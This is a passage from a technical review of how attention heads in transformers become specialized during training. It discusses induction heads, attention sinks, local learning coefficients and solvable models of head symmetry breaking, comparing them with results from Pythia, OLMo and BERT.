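Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained a two-layer transformer with only one head in each layer, and it still formed an induction head. Three weight directions accounted for the circuit, corresponding to attending to the previous token, matching, and copying the result to the output.

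A simpler solution appeared first, in which the model memorized which token usually follows which. This weakened the signal for learning the induction circuit, because memory already handled many of the predictions. If f is the share of tokens too rare to memorize, and v is the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner, the remaining signal is

f + (1 − f)·v

times its original strength. With both shares at 10 percent, it is 0.19. Competition can therefore lengthen the plateau, but here it is between two ways of predicting the next token and not between equal heads.

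With three layers of one head each, the induction circuit can form in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The initial weights determined which circuit formed, but a circuit's own initial weights were not the only ones that mattered. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large initial weight in the circuit in layers 2 and 3, probably because the latter suppressed the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

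One of the theory's four signs is that a different head takes the induction role in each run, depending on the initial weights, which looks like a broken symmetry between interchangeable heads. Musat and colleagues weakened this evidence by finding the same dependence on initial weights in a network that has no interchangeable heads.

### A task where heads do separate

Symmetry breaking among heads does happen in a simpler task. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer models to predict a token from the 12 before it. These 12 positions formed three groups, each with a different influence on the next token.

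In a model with three heads, all three first attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group while the other two stayed on the first, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. When the heads started out identical, the model learned only the first group. When all groups were equally influential, it learned one group first and then the other two together.

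This is very close to the theory's sequence, including Saad and Solla's series of escapes in order of importance. A previous-token head does this kind of copying from a fixed position, so the first layer of an induction circuit might also form by symmetry breaking. But Yüksel and colleagues gave the three heads separate tasks that all reduce the loss immediately. In an induction circuit, attending to the previous token reduces the loss mainly once another head can use the result.

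### What sets the timing?

In both explanations, the length of the plateau depends partly on chance, because the initial weights can give some heads or circuits a head start. In practice, the timing is surprisingly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on web text and dated the onset of the rise in the best head's prefix-matching score. They found that

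number of updates at onset ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the number of tokens per sequence. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, which use 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

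Aoyama and colleagues also retrained six configurations with two more random seeds each, and the onset barely moved. In the table of escape times from the section on missing plateaus, the slowest 5 percent of seeds took 1.6 to 2.7 times as long as the fastest 5 percent. Three seeds are unlikely to include both extremes, so the stable onset is weak evidence against the theory. It doesn't clearly favour assembly either, because halving the initial strengths in the calculation with three parts would double the length of the plateau.

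When fewer stretches of the training text contained a repeated pair of tokens, prefix matching rose more gradually and ended lower. At the lowest level of repetition, no induction heads formed. The rise also tended to start later with less repetition, as Musat and colleagues' analysis predicts, but this trend was not statistically significant. Induction heads can thus form gradually or suddenly, and the sharpness of the rise is poor evidence about its cause.

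Induction heads form only when repetition is reliable as well as frequent. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. When the same token followed it only 10 percent of the time, no induction heads formed, no matter how often the first token reappeared.

Longer sequences can either delay or speed up the formation of induction heads. In a minimal retrieval task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head formed grew with the square of the context length. In ordinary text, induction heads appeared after fewer updates when sequences were longer, probably because longer sequences provide more tokens per update and more repeated pairs.

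### Attention sinks come later

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared induction heads with attention sinks in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other token, and as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much.

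| Model | Tokens until three induction heads | Tokens until half of all heads are sinks | Growth in the share of sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 300 billion | 11% at 6 billion, 46% at 80 billion, 58% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 0% at 52 billion, 7% at 117 billion, 70% at 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 419 billion | 3.5% at 20 billion, 42% at 104 billion, 51% at 419 billion |

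The long gap is between the first few induction heads and the point where half of all heads are sinks. The first sinks may appear much earlier than that. Pythia and OLMoE already had some sinks at the checkpoint where Xu first found three induction heads, and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before that one.

Sinks spread suddenly in OLMo, between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, and gradually in the other two models. OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Counting heads above a cutoff exaggerates the jump, but most of OLMo's heads still developed sinks in that interval. An abrupt change in attention can therefore make heads more alike rather than divide up their roles.

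### Induction heads don't always keep their role

Xu also found that the set of induction heads changed during training. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it first formed or in the finished model were in it at both times. In OLMo, the set changed because new heads joined. In Pythia and OLMoE, new heads joined and some of the strongest early heads lost the role. One OLMoE head initially gave the correct token 156 times the typical attention, but later gave it no more than any other token.

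Whether such heads still mattered for induction depended on their new role. Removing those that became attention sinks had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers. The OLMoE head had instead begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points. That is a large share, since the finished models scored only about 4 to 5 percent on this difficult test. Xu had one training run per model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance.

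Redundancy probably explains why these heads can change roles while the units in Saad and Solla's model can't. If several heads can do the same job, one of them can change roles without much effect on the loss.

New roles also appear after the jump. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads strengthened sharply at around step 1,000, then levelled off or weakened slightly. Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appeared only at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. The paper concludes that function-vector heads develop from induction heads, so some heads take on this role only after learning to copy.

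## How do attention heads come to differ across checkpoints?

Syntactic and induction scores track one role at a time, so they can't show whether the other heads in a layer were doing the same thing before one specialized. A few studies have compared all the heads of a model at successive checkpoints. In two small transformers, the heads first became more similar and later diverged, as the theory predicts for narrow networks. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, one kind of similarity only increased. The most detailed study doesn't resolve this difference, because it measured how complex each head was, not how similar the heads were.

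### A count of the directions that matter

That study uses the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same function. For a network with given weights, take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the current loss, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. The coefficient is

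λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

in the limit of small ε, so halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ.

Suppose a network has ten weights. The loss rises with the square of any change in six of them and doesn't depend on the other four. Halving the tolerance narrows the region by a factor of √2 in each of the six directions, which shrinks its volume by a factor of 8, so λ is 3. Each direction in which the loss rises with the square adds a half to λ, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds a quarter, and a flat direction adds nothing. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights barely change the loss.

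Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, refined the measure. They got a coefficient for a single head by holding all the other weights fixed, and one for a particular kind of data, such as computer code, by computing the loss on that data. In theory, the sign flips and changes of basis that spoil comparisons between query matrices don't affect the coefficient, because it depends on the weights only through the loss.

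Nobody can measure such volumes directly in thousands of dimensions. Wang and colleagues instead let the head's weights wander at random around their current values and recorded how much the loss rose:

estimate = nβ · (average loss while wandering − loss at the start).

Each setting of the weights is visited with probability proportional to exp(−nβ · loss − (γ/2) · squared distance from the start), where n is the number of examples, β is an inverse temperature, and γ sets how strongly the weights are held near the start. A direction with curvature h then contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200, so a direction contributes almost the full ½ if its curvature is far above 7 and almost nothing if it is far below.

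The estimate assumes that the starting weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. If the loss can still fall nearby, the weights will reach some of those lower values as they move, and the estimate will be too low. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the size of any estimate in a transformer. They trust only the order of the estimates, meaning that a head with a higher estimate probably has a higher true coefficient.

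### Sixteen heads in a small language model

They applied the measure to a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no feedforward layers and about 3 million parameters. It was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Earlier work on the same model had divided its training into five stages.

| Stage | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| LM1 | Which token tends to follow which |
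| LM2 | Longer common sequences, with or without gaps ("multigrams") |
| LM3 | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | Induction |
| LM5 | Little that is new, as training converges |

To find a head's role, Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. By the end of training, the first layer had two previous-token heads, one current-token head, and five multigram heads. The second layer had two induction heads and six multigram heads, some of which specialized in closing brackets and quotation marks.

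The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. Heads with the same final role had curves of similar height and shape, and a clustering algorithm given only the curves sorted the heads into groups that largely matched their roles. The groups are somewhat uncertain, because each layer had only eight curves and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. When they split the first layer into two groups, the algorithm put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads.

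The heads' similar starting coefficients are weak evidence for the theory's symmetric phase, because two heads can matter equally to the loss while doing different things. Even untrained heads, whose weights are nearly unrelated, should have similar coefficients, since their weights come from the same distribution. The curves therefore show when the heads stopped being equally complex, but not whether they were ever alike or whether their similarity rose before it fell.

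At step 8,500, near the end of LM3, several first-layer heads were still completing common sequences, including the heads that later attended to the previous token and one that later helped with brackets. But they hadn't all learned the same sequences. One head predicted "ago" after phrases like "one year", and another completed words such as "transient" and "transformation". Because the heads already differed in which sequences they completed, they weren't what the theory means by units without roles of their own.

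#### The same roles in different heads

Three more runs with different random seeds provide rare direct evidence about the theory's fourth sign, that chance decides which unit takes which role. The table numbers the heads in each layer from 0 to 7.

| Run | Current-token head (layer 1) | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
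| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Every run produced the same types of head in different places. Head 6 became the current-token head twice, but if each head is equally likely to take that role, there is a 59 percent chance that some head will take it more than once in four runs. The number of heads per role also varied, with two induction heads in two of the runs and one in the others. Clusters that Wang and colleagues fitted to the first run still grouped most heads correctly in the other three.

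#### Two induction heads that differ on code

In the first run, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training. On code from GitHub, however, head 6 had a clearly higher coefficient than head 7. When Wang and colleagues silenced each head, they found that head 6 mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters and head 7 mattered more for patterns in ordinary language, a difference that would not have shown up in a general induction score.

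Head 7 also formed several thousand steps before head 6. That would fit the theory, in which escapes happen in order of importance, since code is a small part of most text. But head 7 may instead have started closer to the induction role by chance.

#### Where the loss comes in

The overall training loss fell smoothly while the heads were taking on new roles, so their separation doesn't line up with a visible plateau and drop. The induction stage was much clearer in the loss on code. Wang and colleagues also silenced one induction head and measured how much the model still gained from earlier text. The gain from the remaining head stopped growing at about the time that head's coefficient on code peaked.

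This supports the idea that many small drops can add up to a smooth curve. It isn't independent evidence of when the stages begin and end, because the earlier work set their boundaries at turning points in the whole model's coefficient.

### Heads that converge and then separate

Verma directly compared the attention patterns of heads in small transformers that learned modular addition. Such networks often show grokking, meaning they fit their training examples early but start to answer new ones correctly only much later. The main model had four layers with eight heads each and learned sums modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 possible pairs.

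Around the time of grokking, the heads in a layer became more alike, and their average cosine similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995. It later fell to 0.88, while accuracy on new sums stayed high. Across 50 runs, the median cosine similarity rose between epochs 100 and 200, before the heads separated between epochs 1,000 and 3,000.

These changes are larger than they look, because the cosine can't fall below one third however different the heads are. Each input has only three tokens, and in models of this type a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself in every head.

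Results from the heads' outputs were similar but noisier. Verma counted groups of similar outputs among the 32 heads in three runs. The runs began with 8 to 15 groups. One fell to 4 groups at epoch 160 and later reached 24. Another stayed between 9 and 12 around grokking and later reached 20. The third showed no clear pattern.

In Verma's results, the heads separated after accuracy had already levelled off. This would still fit the theory if the loss on new sums fell a little further as the heads separated. In the two-unit example from the first section, specialization brings only a small final drop in the error, which could easily leave accuracy unchanged. The accuracy curve therefore can't show whether the loss fell.

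Verma gave new random weights to two of the eight heads when the heads' entropies were most spread out. This reduced the peak spread in 20 matched pairs of runs. Every network still learned the task and final accuracy didn't change, so the networks evidently didn't need the full amount of differentiation.

### What does a low participation ratio mean?

Verma also tested for broken permutation symmetry using the participation ratio of the heads' covariance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table below covers 11 checkpoints of one run. Its third column converts the ratio back into an effective number of heads out of eight.

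| Time in training | Rescaled ratio | Effective number | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.86 | 7.0 | 0.93 |
| Grokking | 0.71 | 6.0 | Up to 0.995 |
| Epochs 1,000 to 12,500 | 0.18 to 0.55 | 2.3 to 4.9 | As low as 0.88 |
| Epoch 20,000 | 0.13 | 1.9 | About 0.99 |

A falling ratio can't be a general sign that the heads have become distinguishable, which is how Verma interprets it. The ratio was lowest at epoch 20,000 (last row), when the attention patterns were almost identical again and test accuracy had dropped to 46 percent.

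The ratio and the cosine can lead to different conclusions because a covariance leaves out whatever stays constant across inputs, and the ratio ignores how large the remaining variation is. If eight heads share the same fixed pattern plus tiny fluctuations, their cosine is close to 1 however the fluctuations are related. The rescaled ratio is close to 1 if the fluctuations are independent and equally large, as in the grokking row, and close to 0 if they rise and fall together, as in the last row. Between those rows, when the cosine was at its lowest, the heads did differ, and the ratio was low then too. A low ratio can therefore occur whether or not the heads differ, and the cosine is needed to determine which is the case.

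Runs with four more seeds followed the same general path, with considerable scatter late in training. The values also depend on how the layers are combined. The 0.13 figure is the median over the four layers, and the mean is 0.25.

The heads also depart from the theory by becoming nearly identical again, since roles in the theory are permanent. In the main run, the heads separated, converged, separated again and finally collapsed together. This final collapse wasn't typical, since 16 of 20 long runs at four strengths of weight decay kept their accuracy to the end. Much stronger weight decay made all the heads identical, as expected from the earlier results on merging units.

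Verma also estimated the local learning coefficient on the same 11 checkpoints and compared it with the spread of the heads' entropies. The correlation was 0.46, but with so few points the true value could lie anywhere from −0.20 to 0.82. It is still unclear whether Wang and colleagues' measure and Verma's detect the same events.

### Two heads that divide up the numbers

In a second small transformer, the loss does drop further as the heads separate. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, a head can solve the task by attending to the smallest number larger than the current one and copying it. The product of a head's value and output matrices, combined with the model's token vectors, shows which numbers the head copies.

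Training went through three stages. The loss fell steeply during the first hundred steps, as the model learned to sort. It then stayed nearly flat, while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally, the heads split the numbers between them into separate blocks, and the loss dropped again. The overlap between the heads rose, peaked before the split, and then fell.

This comes closer to the theory's sequence than anything in BERT or the induction experiments. The task doesn't assign blocks of numbers to different heads, and a single head can learn to sort these lists perfectly, so the division must come from training. The division still appeared when Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, so a pressure toward small weights doesn't cause it.

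However, the loss dropped on lists like those in training but not on lists whose numbers were closer together. The spacing of the numbers in the training lists also affected which roles appeared. Ordinary lists have an average gap of about 4.7 between neighbouring numbers. When the training lists had an average gap of 2.2, the model at first developed in the same way, but one head's range gradually shrank until the head began to suppress the numbers it attended to, while the other head continued to copy. The two heads were specialized but had opposite effects, a little like the ReLU units with negative overlaps in the equilibrium theory.

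The local learning coefficient of the whole model fell as the heads split the numbers between them, which Urdshals and Urdshals interpret as a move to a simpler solution. The coefficient also fell at a similar time, though less, in a one-head version of the model, which has no second head to split the numbers with. A falling coefficient alone therefore doesn't show that heads have specialized.

### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

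Public checkpoints allow similar studies of ordinary language models, though these usually examine the heads' roles rather than how alike the heads are. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how the Pythia models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences and tested how well that distance predicted people's judgments of how related the two meanings were.

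Performance jumped at around steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had nearly reached its final performance by step 2,000, 1.4 percent of the way through training. Over the same period, two heads in its third layer began to attend strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling these heads harmed performance more than disabling two other heads in that layer.

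The two heads looked alike on this test but weren't doing the same thing. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 attended to "of". Head 2 was mostly a previous-token head, which had found the right word because adjectives usually come right before their nouns. Disabling head 1 did more harm early in training, while disabling head 2 did more harm later, a shift Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

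In a model with 410 million parameters, some heads found the informative word even when its position or part of speech changed. Disabling the chosen heads in this model had about 30 times less effect than in the small model. The larger model has many more heads, and Rivière and Trott suggest that their functions overlap.

The results fit the theory's third sign, since a role strengthens as performance jumps. They don't test the first sign, which concerns similarity between heads. Pythia's induction heads also strengthen at around step 1,000, so the timing isn't specific to ambiguity. Computing the cosine similarity between heads 1 and 2 at each of the small model's 154 checkpoints would show whether they were more alike before the jump.

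### Larger language models and vision transformers

For larger models, the best evidence on how similar heads are comes from OLMo-2 7B. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* compares the key, query and value matrices of the model's heads from step 100 to the end of training, after about 4 trillion tokens. It counts the directions that heads in a layer share by adding up the ranks of their individual matrices and subtracting the rank of the single matrix formed by placing them side by side. A change of basis inside a head doesn't affect this count, so it avoids the main problem with comparing individual matrices.

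At step 100, the heads in each layer shared fewer than five directions. The overlap between their keys then grew throughout training, while the overlap between their queries grew more slowly. Their value matrices remained nearly perpendicular. The heads thus came to use more of the same information to compute their attention weights, but kept extracting different information from the tokens they attended to.

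The attention heads' activity followed the same trend. At first, the head whose activity best predicted another's was almost always in a different layer. After 50,000 to 100,000 training steps, it was usually in the same layer.

Likeness rises in this model, as predicted, but there is no sign of the later fall. This may be because heads with shared keys can still have different roles. Two heads can use the same features of a token but attend to different values of those features. The checkpoints are also widely spaced, so they could have missed a brief rise and fall early on. Comparing the heads' query-key products at the same checkpoints would be a better test.

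There is less evidence from vision transformers. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compares attention in two BERT models and one vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and finds that it is very similar between layers, especially adjacent ones. In the larger BERT model, the best-matching heads of successive layers had a similarity of around 0.8. These models were fully trained, so the comparison can't show how the similarity arose. Heads in different layers also aren't interchangeable, and picking the best match raises the score. A proper test could use the OpenCLIP checkpoints that Mohan and colleagues used to study striped patterns, measuring the similarity of all pairs of heads within each layer with the untrained model as the baseline.

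## Do solvable models of attention match what is seen in BERT?

Nobody has measured how alike BERT's heads are just before its loss drops. Theorists have instead calculated the overlaps between heads in attention models simple enough to solve. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) compares one such model with a small BERT trained on data sets of different sizes. The model's curves look like BERT's, but BERT's curves track only the best head's grammar score, so they can't show whether the heads were ever interchangeable.

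### Finding one token among many

The model comes from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026). Its input is a sequence of L tokens, each a list of D numbers. Every token contains noise, and only one, at a random position in each sequence, also contains a signal. The model has to output that token.

The signal is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, called features. The simplest version has two. The constant feature has the same sign in every sequence, and the flipping feature is positive in half the sequences and negative in the other half.

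Each head has a single weight vector and scores each token by taking the inner product of that vector with the token. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The model's output is the unweighted average of its heads' outputs. It has no value matrices or feedforward layers, so it relies entirely on attention.

Two tables of overlaps describe the model, as in Saad and Solla's theory. If k_h is the weight vector of head h and k*_f is the direction of feature f, then, up to a scaling factor,

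m_hf = k_h·k*_f and q_hh′ = k_h·k_h′.

The head-feature overlap m corresponds to the student-teacher overlap R, and the head-head overlap q corresponds to the student-student overlap Q. For large D, m and q determine the error and how it changes during training.

Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the error reduces to the sum, over all tokens, of the squared difference between the attention averaged across heads and the ideal, which is 1 on the right token and 0 elsewhere. With ten tokens and evenly spread attention, the error is 0.9. If one of two heads puts all its attention on the right token and the other spreads its attention evenly, the error is 0.225. A softmax head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still adds noise.

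### Learning together, then separating

Suppose both heads give all ten tokens the same score, so each head puts 0.1 of its attention on the right token. A head that aligns with the constant feature raises the right token's score in every sequence. If the score rises by 1, the attention on that token rises to 0.23. For small changes, the gain is roughly proportional to the change in score, so training pushes every head toward the constant feature from the first step.

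The flipping feature is harder to use, because a head aligned with it attends more to the right token in half of the sequences and less in the rest. Two heads aligned with it in opposite directions can get around this. In any sequence, one head then raises the right token's score by, say, 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Their attention weights on that token become 0.23 and 0.04, which average 0.136, compared with 0.1 without the feature. But this gain grows with the square of the score change. A tenth of the change gives about a hundredth of the gain, so training does very little to separate the heads while they are nearly equal.

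Sagitova and colleagues show that the heads first learn the average signal, here the constant feature, in a time that doesn't grow with D. They separate only after a time proportional to log D, because they escape exponentially from random initial overlaps of about 1/√D, as in Saad and Solla's model. The first stage takes a number of sequences proportional to D, and the second takes a number proportional to D log D.

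In a simulation with two heads, ten tokens and D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant feature at a time of about 1 and separated at about 10. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so with the simulation's learning rate of 0.02, these times correspond to about 50 and 500 steps. If D were a million, its logarithm would be 1.5 times as large, so the heads should separate at a time of roughly 15.

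Likeness between the heads should rise and then fall, as the theory's first sign requires. The weight vectors start out nearly perpendicular. By the end of the first stage, both heads have the same overlap with the constant feature, and Sagitova and colleagues found numerically that the random remainder of each vector tends to die away. If it has gone before the heads separate, their cosine will have risen to nearly 1. Once the heads have overlaps (a, b) and (a, −b) with the two features, the cosine is

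(a² − b²)/(a² + b²),

which is back to 0 when a and b are equal.

This rise depends on the data, however. If every feature is positive as often as negative, the average signal is zero and the heads have nothing to learn together. Their overlaps with the features stay near zero until the heads separate, so during the plateau they have learned nothing, not even a shared partial solution.

#### Roles as combinations of features

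When the features differ in strength, the heads learn them one at a time, starting with the strongest. But with two features that average to zero and four heads, each head responds to both features, with a different combination of signs: plus-plus, plus-minus, minus-plus or minus-minus. A role score that ignored the sign would give all four heads nearly the same profile and miss the specialization. Heads tend to learn single features under a different normalization, called Bayes-softmax, which lets a confident head reduce the influence of the others.

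Heads can also change roles during training. With eight heads, too many sometimes ended up on one side of a feature by chance. A misplaced head could later cross to the other side, which evened out the split and lowered the error. Role changes can therefore occur in a solvable model too, though these were milder than the ones in Pythia and OLMoE.

Sagitova and colleagues also replaced the artificial signal with handwritten digits from MNIST, so the model had to find one image among four patches of noise. As they made the initial weights smaller, the time at which the ten heads separated along each digit's average image became more predictable, after correcting for the logarithm, though this time differed from digit to digit. The digits are real, but everything around them is still noise, so the test is only a small step toward language.

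### Three phases on a fixed data set

Sagitova and colleagues used new sequences at every step, whereas Catteau and colleagues fixed a set of N sequences and studied the weights that minimize the training error plus a penalty on large weights. They measure the amount of data by α = N/D, the number of sequences per dimension. The order of events in training no longer matters, as in the equilibrium theory from the first section.

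With two heads, one constant feature and one flipping feature, the overlaps define three phases. The last column is half the squared distance between the heads' weight vectors, (q₁₁ + q₂₂ − 2q₁₂)/2, up to scaling.

| Phase | Overlap with constant feature | Overlap with flipping feature | Distance between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Equal and positive | Zero for both | Zero |
| Different but unspecialized | Equal and positive | Zero for both | Positive |
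| Specialized | Equal and positive | Equal in size, opposite in sign | Positive |

If the penalty is strong enough, there is no middle phase. The heads are identical until α reaches a threshold, and then their overlaps with the flipping feature grow continuously from zero in opposite directions. The test error has a kink at the threshold but no jump. Catteau and colleagues trained the model from random weights with 2,000 dimensions and ten seeds, and the errors and overlaps matched the calculation.

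With a weak penalty, the heads can become different before they specialize, by fitting chance patterns in the training sequences along directions unrelated to either feature. This is harmful here because the heads then need more data to learn the flipping feature.

The calculation relies on the replica method, a technique from physics whose assumptions nobody has proved for this problem. Catteau and colleagues warn that these assumptions most need checking at low penalties, where the middle phase occurs, but simulations with 6,000 dimensions agreed with the theory there.

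The middle phase probably has no counterpart in training on fresh sequences, because no chance patterns recur for the model to memorize. It is more relevant to models that see the same examples many times, such as image classifiers and the small BERT models below.

### Strong features need less data

In the version without a constant feature, the heads learn nothing useful until α passes a first threshold. The test error rises at first because the model fits noise. At the threshold, the heads specialize along the strongest feature, and at higher values of α they pick up the weaker ones in order of strength. The error curve has a kink at each step. If two features are equally strong, their thresholds coincide.

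Catteau and colleagues also derived the limit for the best possible method, which is given how the data are generated but not the feature directions. It can detect a feature of strength ν (the variance of the feature's weight) only if α exceeds 1/ν², so halving the strength quadruples the data required. With 4,000 dimensions, the limit is 160 sequences for a feature of strength 5 and 250 for one of strength 4. The attention model needs more than this for both features.

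This is Saad and Solla's series of escapes with data set size in place of training time, and it gives a prediction that one can test in a language model. If grammatical relations behave like features of different strengths, heads for some relations should appear with less training data than heads for others.

### One threshold for time and data

When a model trains on fresh text, training time and the amount of data increase together, so either could cause a sudden change. Catteau and colleagues relate the two for the first feature the heads learn, again in the version without a constant feature.

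At zero weights, the slope of the error is zero, but the error curves downward along some directions. Let C be the steepest such curvature along the strongest feature, and let m be the overlap in that direction. Near zero, the error is a constant minus ½Cm². During training, C therefore plays the part of 1/τ in the earlier escape formula. If η sets the size of the initial weights, m starts at about η/√D, and the escape takes a time of about

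log(√D/η)/C.

For a fixed data set, the error counts in proportion to α, and the penalty adds ½λm², where λ is its strength. Together they give

½(λ − αC)m².

Zero weights stop being a minimum when the amount of data, α, exceeds λ/C. Dividing time by log(√D/η) and α by λ makes the time and data thresholds both equal to 1/C.

For standard softmax, Sagitova and colleagues' expansion of the error gives C = ν(L − 1)(L − 2)/(HL³), where L is the number of tokens and H the number of heads. Catteau and colleagues ran a test with ν = 8, five tokens and two heads, so C is 0.384 and 1/C is about 2.6. With their 5,000 dimensions, λ = 3 and η = 0.001, the heads should specialize at a time of about 29, or with about 39,000 sequences. In the simulations, both thresholds were close to the prediction.

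The match is exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, vanishing initial weights and a very strong penalty. A strong penalty stops the model from memorizing noise, which rules out the middle phase. The result also covers only the first escape from zero weights, so it doesn't include a stage in which the heads share a solution. Catteau and colleagues expect the mechanism to remain in more realistic settings, but with different numbers.

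### What other solvable models do first

In some solvable models of in-context learning, the heads also take on separate roles, but without sharing a solution beforehand. Each input contains several examples of a linear rule, which the model has to apply to a new case. The rule changes from input to input, so the model can't memorize it.

Siyu Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, split the problem into several independent tasks. They prove that training begins with a slow warm-up, then the loss falls quickly as each task goes to one head, and finally training converges. The initial weights decide the outcome, because the head with the largest initial output weight for a task stays ahead and ends up handling that task. The loss curve has the expected plateau and drop, but each head favors its own task from the start.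 The proof requires a special form of initial weights.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) removed the softmax from attention in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. When they trained each head's query and key matrices as a single merged matrix, the loss stayed flat and then dropped once. With separate query and key matrices, it dropped several times, with a plateau before each drop. In a run with four input dimensions and four heads, the loss dropped four times. At each drop, the key weights of another head aligned with a new direction of the data, starting with the direction of largest variance. With enough heads, the two versions can compute the same functions, so the number of drops depends on whether the query and key matrices are merged as well as on the task.

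The sparse-pattern task of Yüksel and colleagues is closer to Saad and Solla's model because all the heads first attend to the most important group of positions. For a simplified version, they prove that heads that start almost equal stay together for a time that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the initial difference between them. When one head moves to the next group, the value matrices of the remaining heads change to cancel the errors it introduces during the move.

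| Model | Before the heads separate | How they divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| One token, with a constant feature | All learn the constant feature | Opposite signs of the flipping feature |
| One token, features averaging zero | None learns a feature | Combinations of signs |
| Sparse patterns | All learn the most important group | One group per head |
| Several regression tasks | Each leans toward its own task | One task per head |
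| Linear attention, separate queries and keys | None learns a direction | One data direction per head |

The heads separate in steps in all five models, but only two models have a stage in which the heads learn the same thing. A sudden rise in role scores would fit any row of the table. To tell which row BERT belongs to, we need to know what its heads were doing before the rise.

### BERT on data sets of different sizes

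The original BERT study followed syntactic attention over training time. Catteau and colleagues instead trained a separate model on each of 21 data sets drawn from books and Wikipedia. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 7.7 million tokens in the largest, and each set contained all the smaller ones.

Catteau and colleagues trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, from random weights, with five seeds per training-set size. Training lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about 43 passes through the largest set and about 2,560 through the smallest. They hid the same words on every pass, unlike in standard BERT training, because changing the hidden words would in effect create new data.

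Models trained on small sets soon overfit, so Catteau and colleagues saved the weights every 250 steps and reported results for the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 2,048 held-out sequences. They measured the attachment score on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences with known parses.

The score stayed low for small data sets, rose sharply over a limited range of sizes and then levelled off. The training and validation losses changed abruptly over the same range, and the five seeds differed most there. These curves look much like the solvable model's curves of error and head-feature overlap against the amount of data.

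Longer runs of 15,000 steps make it less likely that small sets scored low only because the best checkpoint came before syntactic heads had time to form. Catteau and colleagues followed models trained on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences and found that the score jumped during training only when the set was large enough, and then stayed high. A small set may still stop heads from forming for a reason unrelated to symmetry, since a model that has memorized its training text has little loss left to drive further change.

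#### Four relations, one threshold

They also computed separate scores for the four most frequent relations: determiners, subjects, nouns that modify other nouns, and words, such as prepositions, that attach to a noun. All four scores rose at about the same data set size. Catteau and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns syntactic structure in a coordinated way, and suggest that other kinds of rule might have different thresholds.

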